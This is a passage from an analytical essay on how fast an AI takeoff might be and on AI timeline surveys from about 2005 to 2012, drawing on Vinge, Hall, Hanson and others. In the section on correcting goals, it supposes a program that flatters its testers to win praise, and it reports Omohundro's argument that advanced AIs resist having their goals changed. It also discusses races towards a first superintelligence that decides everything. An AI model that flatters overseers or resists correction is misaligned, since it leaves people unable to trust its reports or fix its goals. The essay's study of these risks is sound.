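In the second timeline, each improvement helps only a little, and most of the progress comes from cheaper computers. Experts argue about whether the program is really at human level. Few employers care, because $10 million a year is a lot to pay for one worker. If the price of computing halves every year, however, the program costs about $160,000 a year in 2018, less than many senior lawyers earn, and about $40,000 in 2020, roughly an office worker's salary. On price alone, it would therefore replace the best-paid intellectual workers first. Because it doesn't sleep, it can work about four times as many hours as a person, which brings both dates forward by about two years.

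In a gradual takeoff, firms have years of warning and can retrain their staff or build a competing program. Governments can hold inquiries, require safety tests and tax the machines. The United States holds five presidential elections before superintelligence arrives in 2032. Pay falls in jobs that the program does more cheaply, though people whose work it makes more valuable may earn more.

### How much warning people would get

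In his 2005 talk, Vinge imagined a hard takeoff beginning as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup (perhaps an accidental one), or as the climax of a military arms race. Outsiders would have no reason to be watching in the first two cases, and the people involved in the third would want to keep it secret. Another speaker at the conference reported in *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that everyone there wanted a soft takeoff, which would give people a chance to adjust, though he doubted they would have any choice.

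Vinge spoke again in San Francisco in February 2007, about futures without a singularity. His notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), contain no estimate of how long a takeoff would last and no preference between a hard and a soft one. The only duration comes from a summary by the host, Stewart Brand. In it, Vinge expected AIs to soar past human ability "with shocking suddenness" but doubted that they would exterminate people, because they would be wise enough to keep us as a backup. Brand asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, and Vinge answered, "About four hours." He may have been partly joking, and his estimate covered only the dangerous period, not the whole takeoff. But it is consistent with the hundred hours he had suggested in 2005, and would leave people hardly any time to act.

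Yudkowsky had given a wider range in the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues. He claimed that he could create a superhuman AI within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* attributed a more modest argument to Yudkowsky, that there is no reason in advance to expect a self-improving AI to improve at a rate people can react to. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes people will have time to react, but showing that they won't would take a separate argument about the strength of the feedback.

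Even a gradual takeoff might move too fast for some people. In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney worried about "social shear", in which some people push ahead with new technology as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited growth. That limit would slow an AI's effects on factories and offices, but not its progress inside a computer.

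### Hall's reasons for a lack of alarm

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also led the Foresight Institute, thought people would have considerably longer. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and their owners already had other uses for them. Nobody had a complete theory of the mind, and even with one, writing the software would take years and the early versions would be full of bugs. Computers were also particularly bad at writing programs, so Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

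Hall also doubted that human-level intelligence was enough for unlimited self-improvement. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Learning programs such as Lenat's Eurisko had stopped making progress, and a brilliant scientist can get stuck in old ideas. The scientific community does better because its members try different approaches and eventually abandon the ones that fail. Hall saw no upper limit to what it could learn. He concluded that a takeoff needed a community of AIs, each as capable as a research scientist, and would therefore be slower than people like Vinge feared.

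But Hall also calculated that if Moore's law continued, ten years after the first human-level AI the same program would run a thousand times as fast as a person on a computer of the same price, even if nobody had improved it. It could read a book in one second, complete a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Copies of one good AI researcher could also form the community he thought a takeoff needed. Hall's argument is therefore a better reason to expect several years of warning than to expect slow later stages. In the second timeline, the most dangerous changes could all come in the last few years before 2032.

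Tim Tyler's *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off* describes another argument from a 2008 paper by Hall. Hall argued that an AI has to earn a living, so it can invest only a small part of its resources in improving itself. Tyler generally agreed with the spirit of Hall's conclusions but found many of his points unconvincing. This argument seems reasonable for a program that has to support itself, but a rich company or an army could fund the program and let it spend all its time on self-improvement.

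### Whether anyone could correct its goals

Suppose the company in the example wanted a program that does useful research, but the program has learned to seek its testers' praise instead. In the second timeline, the testers might notice in 2013 that its reports flatter them, and correct this in the next version. With one new version a year, they would have about twenty chances to do so before 2032. In the first timeline, the program might write a new version every day, and could copy the flaw into the next one before anyone had finished reading the previous day's records.

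The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro thought harmless goals were not enough to make an AI safe. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AIs will tend to protect their goals from being changed unless their designers counteract this drive. A program that wants praise, for example, has a reason to prevent its programmers from making it want something else, because it would then receive less praise. If Omohundro was right, people can easily correct a mistake in an AI's goals only while the AI is too weak to resist. A gradual takeoff lengthens that period, but this doesn't help if the mistake stays hidden until the AI is strong.

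In his essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might have somewhat more trouble preserving its goals if it wrote its successor from scratch, though it would have no particular reason to do so. He also thought real progress would involve too many sudden jumps, bottlenecks and insights for mathematics to predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively. If so, programmers couldn't time a safety check for shortly before the AI became too powerful, and would have to get its goals right before the takeoff began.

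Hall was more hopeful about the machines' characters. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he contrasted a hard takeoff, in which a "psychopathic AI" suddenly comes to dominate everyone, with a future in which AIs become more moral as they develop. He argued that humans had become better because they had become smarter, and that machines could go further because they would not have our animal heritage. But human morality developed over a very long time among people who had to live with one another. An AI with no equals after five weeks would not have that history, so Hall's hope fits a gradual takeoff much better. Even then, his hope depends on greater intelligence improving an AI's goals, and if Omohundro is right, a more intelligent AI might just be better at defending the goals it already has.

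### Leads and races

In the first timeline, a rival project that is six months behind has no chance to compete, because the takeoff is over in five weeks. The takeoff in the second timeline lasts 20 years, so a competent rival has plenty of time to make up a six-month gap.

A company would risk much more by delaying for safety in a hard takeoff than in a gradual one. Suppose it could run a six-week safety test, and its nearest rival is a month behind. In a gradual takeoff, the test would cost the company six weeks of sales in a market that will last for decades. In a hard takeoff, the delay might let the rival reach superintelligence first and decide everything from then on. The company would then probably run the test only if it trusted the rival to run one too, or believed an untested AI would be too dangerous to be of any use to the winner. Belief in a hard takeoff can therefore start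 a race even if the belief is wrong. A government that thinks the first superintelligence will settle every later conflict has a strong motive to hurry and to hide what it is doing.

In 2010 Vinge asked whether the "first-movers" would prevent other kinds of mind from developing. He compared the coming era with the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared over some millions of years. He thought as much variety might now appear within decades. But he also pointed out that humans, with whatever enhancements they adopt in the near future, are themselves a kind of first mover, and can keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. People could make good use of this head start if the transition took twenty years, but probably not if it took five weeks.

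### An economy that doubles every few weeks

Hanson expected even very fast growth to spread across the world economy. He described what that might be like in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He found two past occasions when the economy had suddenly begun to grow much faster, the beginnings of farming and of industry.

He used population for the foraging era, which he thought had risen from about 10,000 to 4 million over some 2 million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or roughly one every 250,000 years. He used estimates of world output for the later eras. The last two rows of the table come from applying his two past speed-ups to the present doubling time.

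| Era | Time to double | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 | About 60 times |
| Next, if it resembles industry | 3 months | – | 60 times |
| Next, if it resembles farming | 22 days | – | 250 times |

Hanson wrote that the next economy would double "in somewhere from a week to a month", which is faster than his figures imply. The range of possible growth is wide. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 22 days grows about 100,000-fold.

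Hanson thought that if the change were as gradual, relative to the growth rates involved, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal. It might then grow a millionfold in the next two years. Governments would see about three years of increasingly strange statistics before growth became extreme, compared with five weeks in the first timeline and twenty years in the second.

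Hanson argued that only a cheap substitute for human labour could have such an effect. Even atom-by-atom manufacturing would mainly reduce the cost of factory capital, and manufacturing was less than 10 per cent of the US economy. Wages directly accounted for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He thought the best chance of getting a substitute within a century was to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy only millions, and the millionth a few thousand or less.

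Growth would then accelerate for three reasons. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and teachers can raise a human one. Computer prices have long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of a machine worker would fall as fast as those prices. And computers would improve even faster as more people used and studied them. None of this requires a machine more intelligent than a person, or a program that rewrites itself.

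The growth Hanson expected doesn't require a dominant project either. It would come from vast numbers of firms using machine workers. He mentioned the idea of a single machine that improves itself unnoticed for a week and then takes over the world, but attributed it to "a few" people and thought such scenarios were unlikely any time soon.

The speed of a takeoff and the concentration of power are separate questions. Thousands of competing firms could share an economy that doubles every month, and one government could keep a monopoly on AI throughout a twenty-year takeoff. Breaking up a monopoly would not make a fast-growing economy easier to keep up with, and slowing AI down would not by itself break up a monopoly.

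Hanson did expect another kind of concentration, in which investors would copy the most productive minds and ignore the rest, producing "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects". Trillions of workers might all be copies of a few unusually docile people, even if they worked for many employers.

### Two jumps are a small sample

Hanson's pattern comes from just two well-supported transitions. He suggested that the growth of animal brains and of the universe might count as earlier eras, but called this very speculative. He thought it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns we can see.

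With so few cases, very different patterns fit equally well. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, a 2009 essay, used the same two speed-ups to predict a much milder change. Its author noticed that if each era were faster than the last by the same factor, growth would become infinite on a definite date, which he thought physically implausible. He proposed instead that each speed-up would be about a quarter of the previous one, so that 15 would follow 250 and 60. After a shift lasting roughly a decade, probably in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s, the economy would then double about once a year, which was also close to the pace of Moore's law. He admitted that part of his reasoning was "a shot in the dark", but his pattern has as much support from the past speed-ups as Hanson's does.

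The date is just as uncertain. If each era lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next transition is already overdue. Hanson would expect it in about 2075 if the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, his figure for the growth of brains. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had used a different model, based on investment supply and demand, and concluded that fast growth might begin in about a century and a half.

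The two past transitions also differed from each other. In a mailing-list message from 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson wrote that the change to farming was sharp because farming seemed to have replaced hunting, while the change to industry was smoother because industry had worked alongside farming. He called a doubling time of weeks "a fantastic and radical prediction" that was perhaps worth studying further. That is about the right level of confidence, because growth has sped up enormously before, so another jump would not be unprecedented, but two cases are too few to predict whether the next economy would double in a year or in three weeks.

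### Wages when machine labour is cheap

Hanson's prediction about wages depends less on these growth rates. A machine can raise the value of a person's work or do the work instead. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and designers but lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. Hanson thought machines had mostly raised wages overall up to 2008.

He compared human jobs to a landscape in which the tasks people do best are on the highest ground and a rising sea covers the tasks machines do better. For a long time, the sea would cover only a strip of shore at a time. But a machine that copied a human brain would be about equally good at most human jobs, so those jobs would form a wide, flat plateau. Once the sea reached its edge, a small rise would flood all of it. A few peaks might remain, because some rich people would still want human servants and entertainers,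 and pay for those jobs could rise. If machines took over those jobs too, wages would fall so far that most people could not live on them.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Hanson, describes the same sequence over time in its abstract. At first wages rise as computers become more productive, but once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. In the second timeline, an office worker would compete with a program that costs $40,000 a year in 2020 and $10,000 in 2022. So rising wages in, say, 2016 would be poor evidence that workers are safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall might have only two or three years to respond.

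After that, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. Hanson expected owners of land, and of businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every three months, a $10,000 investment that kept pace would be worth $160,000 after a year, while someone with no investments would still have nothing. Hanson thought any small part of the total wealth should be enough for people to live comfortably, but that doesn't guarantee everyone would get a share. The twenty years of the second timeline would give governments time to spread ownership or tax it, whereas a five-week takeoff would leave shares and land with whoever already owned them, assuming property rights survived at all.

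A fast-growing economy shared by many firms might still be bad for the machines working in it. If copying them is cheap, their number grows faster than the economy, so each one's pay falls until it covers only a tiny body or virtual office, some electricity and a network connection. If such machines count as people, this economy might not be good for most of the people in it.

### The case for and against the gradual path

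According to the LessWrong Wiki, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all thought that a soft takeoff would be safer and easier to engineer than a hard one. The wiki adds that people should find it easier to make an AI friendly if they keep control of its rise. This is a strong argument if people use the extra time to study real systems and learn from mistakes while the mistakes are still small.

But other dangers continue during a gradual takeoff. In a 2007 talk, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software never catches up with hardware and strong AI never arrives. It could lead to a peaceful golden age, to repeated collapses and recoveries, or to a nuclear war brought on partly by environmental stress. He found the collapses much more plausible than the golden age. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.5 per cent a year (an invented figure), it would be almost 10 per cent over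 twenty years. A superintelligence might be able to prevent it. So a gradual takeoff is safer overall only if the extra time reduces the danger from AI by more than the other dangers add. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan relied on a similar comparison, with nanotechnology as the other danger.

A gradual takeoff also allows more projects to reach a dangerous level. If ten projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 40 per cent. In a hard takeoff, perhaps only the first project's mistake would matter. But a single mistake is easier to survive if nine other projects of similar strength can help contain it, and the winner of a race might well have taken more risks than a project with twenty years to work. Comparing the risks therefore requires some idea of how much damage one project could do, as well as how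 many projects there would be.

It isn't clear that anyone could choose between a hard and a gradual takeoff. Vinge thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile. In 2005 he suggested encouraging intelligence amplification, which means using computers or biology to make people more intelligent. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, and it might help them keep up as a runaway approached, though he accepted that it might not slow the transition at all. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge considered the objection valid, and proposed doing the research in public and letting as many people as possible benefit from it. By 2010 he was warning that even intelligence amplification would not be especially safe if an extreme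 form arrived abruptly.

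## Surveys and collections of predictions

Vinge, Hall and Hanson each described a takeoff in some detail. Others collected many people's predictions, either by gathering dates from published statements or by polling a particular group. These collections can show how common dates like 2009 and 2012 were, and whether the people who named dates shared a bias, but they can't establish when AI will arrive.

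### Kelly's list

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, thought that forecasters tend to choose dates within their own lifetimes. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly 2007) starts from a talk that Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave in Austria in 1993. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. According to one colleague, Rodney Brooks, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this, compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy, and found that the two matched in every case. But she never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

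Kelly and a researcher therefore made a new list of predicted singularity dates and the predictors' birth years. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same wishful pattern in predictions about other technologies, so Kelly named his idea after both Maes and Garreau. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's "law" holds that most favourable predictions about technology fall before that point.

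His own result was much weaker than the one Maes reported. Only half of the people on the list predicted a singularity before their own deaths, even assuming they lived to 100. Someone aged 40 in 2007 would reach 100 in 2067, so any earlier date would pass this test. Kurzweil, born in 1948, passes because he predicted 2045, when he would be 97.

The list also had bad data. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong who knew the work of several people on the list later complained that Kelly had turned ranges into single years. Kelly put Bostrom under 2004, although Bostrom spread his probability over the whole twenty-first century and beyond. (The number may have come from Bostrom's hardware calculation, in which 2004 is the earliest year for a fast enough computer.) Kelly put Yudkowsky under 2005, the bottom of a range that ran to 2020 and that Yudkowsky had since disowned. He put Marvin Minsky,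 one of the founders of AI, under 2070, although Minsky had also said "5 to 500" years, so Kelly didn't use the low end consistently.

The commenter also noticed that the list omitted Turing, Good, and several well-known scientists who expected superintelligent machines to arrive long after their own deaths. People who think a singularity is more than a century away have little reason to name a year for it, or even to use the word.

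Even if Kelly was right, a wish to live forever might explain why someone predicts 2045 instead of 2090, but it would not explain the earliest dates, such as 2012. Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties in 2005 and could expect to live another fifty years, so a singularity in 2040 would have saved him as well as one in 2005 or 2012.

### What the polls found

Surveys can remedy a bad list of predictions by asking people directly. *AI Impacts' AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes a dozen surveys, and the table shows the five closest to the mid-2000s.

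| Poll | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies, few of them in AI | The knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to a brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | People at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, number unknown | Computers able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never |
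| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | Passing the Turing test | Medians of 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on the effects of general AI | Human-level machine intelligence | Medians of 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

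These results limit how many people can have expected human-level AI before 2015. At AI@50, 82 per cent chose "more than 50 years" or "never", which leaves at most 18 per cent for all dates up to 2056 combined. But the question was demanding. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats a comment by Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, that some people may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, and that many respondents were probably students.

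Bruce Klein's poll probably over-represented people who expected AGI early. He worked for Novamente and the Singularity Institute at the time, according to a footnote in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends". Novamente was aiming for 2012, so if that date had wide support anywhere, it should have been among Klein's friends. Yet the median answer was between 2030 and 2050, so at most half can have given a date before 2030, let alone before 2015.

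The 2011 poll gives the tightest limit. Its 35 respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the earliest year anyone gave for a 10 per cent chance was 2015. By 2011, though, 2012 was only a year away and there was no sign of a human-level machine, so an arrival by 2012 was much easier to rule out than it had been in 2006.

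### The specialists of 2009

The AGI-09 poll is more informative because 17 of its 21 respondents were doing AI research. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the poll, which was taken at a conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven respondents were academics (six of them doctoral students), eight worked at companies or independent research organisations, one was a nonprofit administrator and one was a patent attorney. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level.

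The median respondent gave a machine a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, so at least half of the group can't have thought a pass before 2015 any likelier than that. The optimistic predictions were mostly for the 2020s. One respondent, in a blog post on the results also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), read from the survey's chart that 42 per cent expected a pass in ten to twenty years, or between 2019 and 2029. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (destinyland, 2010), a summary for the technology site Slashdot, reported that seven people expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years and five expected superhuman intelligence by then too.

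The AGI-09 respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. Some thought a Nobel-winning machine would be easier to build than one that could pass the Turing test, because the second machine would also have to fake human boredom and irrationality. Others thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. Two respondents who both predicted human-level AI in 2030 could therefore have meant quite different machines. The Turing test was also ambiguous. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organisers told people who asked to think of a one-hour conversation, since a chatbot might get through a five-minute one by tricks.

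The answers about money are awkward for Goertzel, who helped run the survey and had made nearly all his own dates depend on funding. The organisers asked how respondents' dates would change if the field received $100 billion a year, although some people saw $1 billion because of a typing error. The dates moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought so much money would slow the field by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and his colleagues pointed out that the respondents had no selfish reason to say so, because they would have been among the first to benefit from the money.

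This doesn't quite contradict Goertzel's claim about Novamente. Giving a hundred billion dollars to the whole field is different from giving $5 million to one team with the right design, and several respondents favoured modest grants to many groups. The blogger thought two to four billion dollars over ten years, divided among competing teams, would almost certainly be enough. But if breakthroughs are the bottleneck, money will help only a team that has already made them.

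Goertzel and his colleagues concluded that "human-level AGI just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief, but their figures support a milder claim. The academic version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), says that most of the experts expected human-level AI "within upcoming decades", which fits a median of 2040. The magazine article also claimed that responses at AI@50 broadly agreed with this, although four-fifths of the people there had said more than fifty years or never.

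### Legg's distribution

Very few individuals gave probabilities unless a survey asked for them. One exception was Shane Legg, who was studying neuroscience in London in 2009 and cofounded the AI company DeepMind the following year. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025, adding that sceptics would deny it when it happened. In a post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he replaced the single year with a distribution. His most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028 because he also gave the 2030s a fair amount of probability. He was 90 per cent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

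Those numbers leave only 10 per cent for the years before 2018 and after 2036 combined, so Legg must have given 2012 very little chance. A list like Kelly's would have left this out. If Kelly had treated Legg's range as he treated Yudkowsky's, he would have listed Legg under 2018.

Legg also gave reasons. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. Neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. He doubted that neuroscience would explain the cortex soon, but guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would have layered networks powerful enough to do its job.

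Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He argued that if equally clever people who knew as much about AI and the brain would give very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent sure. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed the same mix of subjects roughly agreed with him, but conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he had asked. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert in both AI and the brain, who disagreed very strongly. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right, but he didn't widen his range.

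### Ninety-five predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute made a far larger collection than Kelly's. They searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used these to test Kelly's law and an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away.

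To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a prediction gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median. If a prediction covered only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used its date unchanged. He also labelled each author an expert or a non-expert.

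These rules are consistent, unlike Kelly's, but they can still produce odd results. The midpoint of Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020, rounded down, is 2012. One collection could therefore list his statement as a prediction for 2005 and another could list it as a prediction for 2012, though he had singled out neither year.

The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most popular interval was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, chosen by 21 of the 62 experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 per cent). One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off is near enough to make the predictor's work look relevant but too distant to embarrass him during his career. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern among experts weak evidence of a preference for such dates, and about two-thirds of the experts chose another interval.

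The builders were bolder than the typical predictor. Voss and Novamente allowed about five or six years and Lenat ten, so they could expect to be around when their dates arrived. That is to their credit, but it doesn't make the dates more likely to be right.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, most of them made before AI research lost much of its funding in the 1980s. The failed predictions gave dates about as far in the future as the rest did. This suggests that people were still choosing dates in the same way, but it doesn't prove the newer dates wrong, since someone who says "twenty years" in every decade may eventually be right.

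Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn how they did, as weather forecasters do. Human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody has had practice at predicting it. In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh found it hard to tell in advance which forecasters to trust. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its day but was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field, was much closer.

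Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the claim that people expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested a later version of the data and found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the predicted number of years until AI, which means that age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation. If people tied their predictions to their own deaths, the correlation would be strongly negative, because somebody aged 60 would expect AI about thirty years sooner than somebody aged 30.

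Both tests refute the idea that people put AI *at the end* of their lives. They don't refute Kelly's weaker claim that people put it somewhere *within* their lives, but that claim is nearly trivial. If most people say "in about twenty years" whatever their age, most of them will expect to live to see it. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for mind uploading, the subject of Maes's talk, because uploading might save a person from death and human-level AI by itself would not.

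### Who ends up in the sample

Even an honestly conducted poll can be badly misleading if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 expect human-level AI within twenty years and 900 think it is much further off. If half of the optimists but only 2 per cent of the others attend a conference about building it, the audience contains 50 optimists and 18 others. A poll of that audience would find that 74 per cent expect human-level AI within twenty years, compared with 10 per cent of the whole group.

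AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect early predictions from specialists in general AI. People who think a goal is near are more likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these specialists have probably thought about the problem more than anybody else, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

Collections of public statements have a similar problem, because people with striking views are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts reports that published predictions from before 1980 look more optimistic than later ones, but that a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists by Donald Michie does not. Fewer than a third of them expected adult-level machine intelligence by 1992, and the median estimate was fifty years. The field's early reputation for wild optimism may come largely from the researchers who spoke publicly the most. The bias can also run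 the other way, because some researchers who had lived through the disappointments of the 1980s refused to name dates for fear of raising expectations again.

The polls also reached similar kinds of people, so their agreement on roughly 2040 or 2050 is weaker evidence than it seems. The blog post announcing *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom's report on that year's poll, called the respondents self-selected and suggested that people who tend to answer such surveys have "a fairly similar mental model".

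The predicted date can depend heavily on the question. Hanson informally asked about ten experts how far their own branch of AI had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. About half of the answers fell between 5 and 10 per cent. At 10 per cent every twenty years, reaching human ability would take two centuries. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers who were not specialists in general AI gave a median date of at least 2056 when asked about machines that outperform people at every task, and at least 2106 when asked about one occupation after another. When organisers repeated the survey with 1,714 people in 2023, the median was 2047, according to AI Impacts.

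### Opinions on takeoff speed

None of the polls from 2005 to 2009 asked directly how long a takeoff would last. The best evidence comes from a slightly later poll by Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed 170 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of two conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and researchers from a list of the 100 leading people in AI. They asked respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist one day. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would exist within two years after that, and within thirty.

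The median answers, which Brian Tomasik quotes on his website Reducing Suffering, were a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The usual definitions of a hard takeoff all put it at less than two years, so the typical respondent gave it at most a 10 per cent chance. Most respondents still expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI eventually.

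The average for two years was 19 per cent, nearly double the median, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Tomasik estimated from the standard deviation of 24 points that about 16 per cent of respondents gave more than 43 per cent, if the answers followed a bell curve. He doubted that they did, and they can't have, because the same curve would put about a fifth of the answers below zero.

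These respondents had no more practice predicting takeoffs than timelines, and takeoff was a side question for most of them. Their answers are evidence that a hard takeoff was a minority view in 2012, as Vinge had already accepted in 2008, but they are little help in judging whether that view was right.

Tomasik also made his own comparison in 2014, charting 23 people by how hard a takeoff they expected and how many years they had worked on commercial software. Those with more experience tended to expect a softer takeoff. This could be because people who have struggled with real programs know how slowly software improves.

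He listed several weaknesses. He had included people whose views he happened to know, and many of his figures were guesses. He cut Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft to about 20 because Gates had spent much of that time on business. He didn't count academic programming. He placed Elon Musk among the believers in a hard takeoff partly because Musk expected human-level AI within a few years, which confuses an early arrival with a fast takeoff. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy objected that experience can narrow a person's view, and that the Uber drivers he asked were not worried about self-driving cars either.

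The pattern in Tomasik's chart may also reflect people's ages and social circles as much as what they had learned from writing software. He observed that the people around the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were mostly in their twenties and thirties and took a hard takeoff more seriously, while older futurists in other organisations tended to expect a soft one. There were also exceptions to the pattern. Paul Christiano, still a graduate student, thought a sudden jump to superhuman AI very unlikely, while Richard Loosemore, who had programmed professionally for about thirty years, expected a rapid one.

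## What happened after 2009 and 2012

At the end of 2009, no machine could match the general intellectual abilities of an adult, or even of a four-year-old. Computers were very good at a few specific tasks. Chess programs beat the best human players, and in 2007 a driverless car from Carnegie Mellon University had covered a 60-mile course through a mock town. Computers were much worse at conversation. At the 2008 Loebner Prize, a yearly contest modelled on the Turing test, a chatbot called Elbot convinced three of the twelve judges that it was a person, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

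Two results from the next three years were more impressive. In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, after about four years of work by a team of researchers. Watson found many possible answers to each clue in its stored text, scored the evidence for each one, and buzzed if the best score was high enough. It could handle puns and obscure facts, but it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". It was built only to play *Jeopardy!* and couldn't discuss the questions it got right.

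AlexNet, a neural network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won a 2012 contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses left out the correct label 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. It could label the objects in photographs but had no other information about them. The researchers trained it in less than a week on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games.

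### The milestones that came due

| Milestone | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novamente's "infant" in a simulated world | 2006 or 2007 | Partly met: its animated figure was learning to play fetch |
| Novamente's equivalent of a young child | 2009 | Not reached, and the project never had full funding |
| Human-level AI, in the unsigned timetable | 2009 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky's 2001 guess of AI beyond human level | 2008 or 2010 | Missed, though he had made it depend on funding |
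| Yudkowsky's target for smarter-than-human AI | 2010 | Never tested: nobody built the seed AI |
| Novamente's strongly self-modifying AI | Possibly from 2010 | Never tested, for lack of funds |
| Human-level AI from Novamente | 2011 or 2012 | Never tested, for lack of funds |
| Voss's AI | September 2012 | Missed |
| Superintelligence and singularity, in the unsigned timetable | 2012 | Missed |

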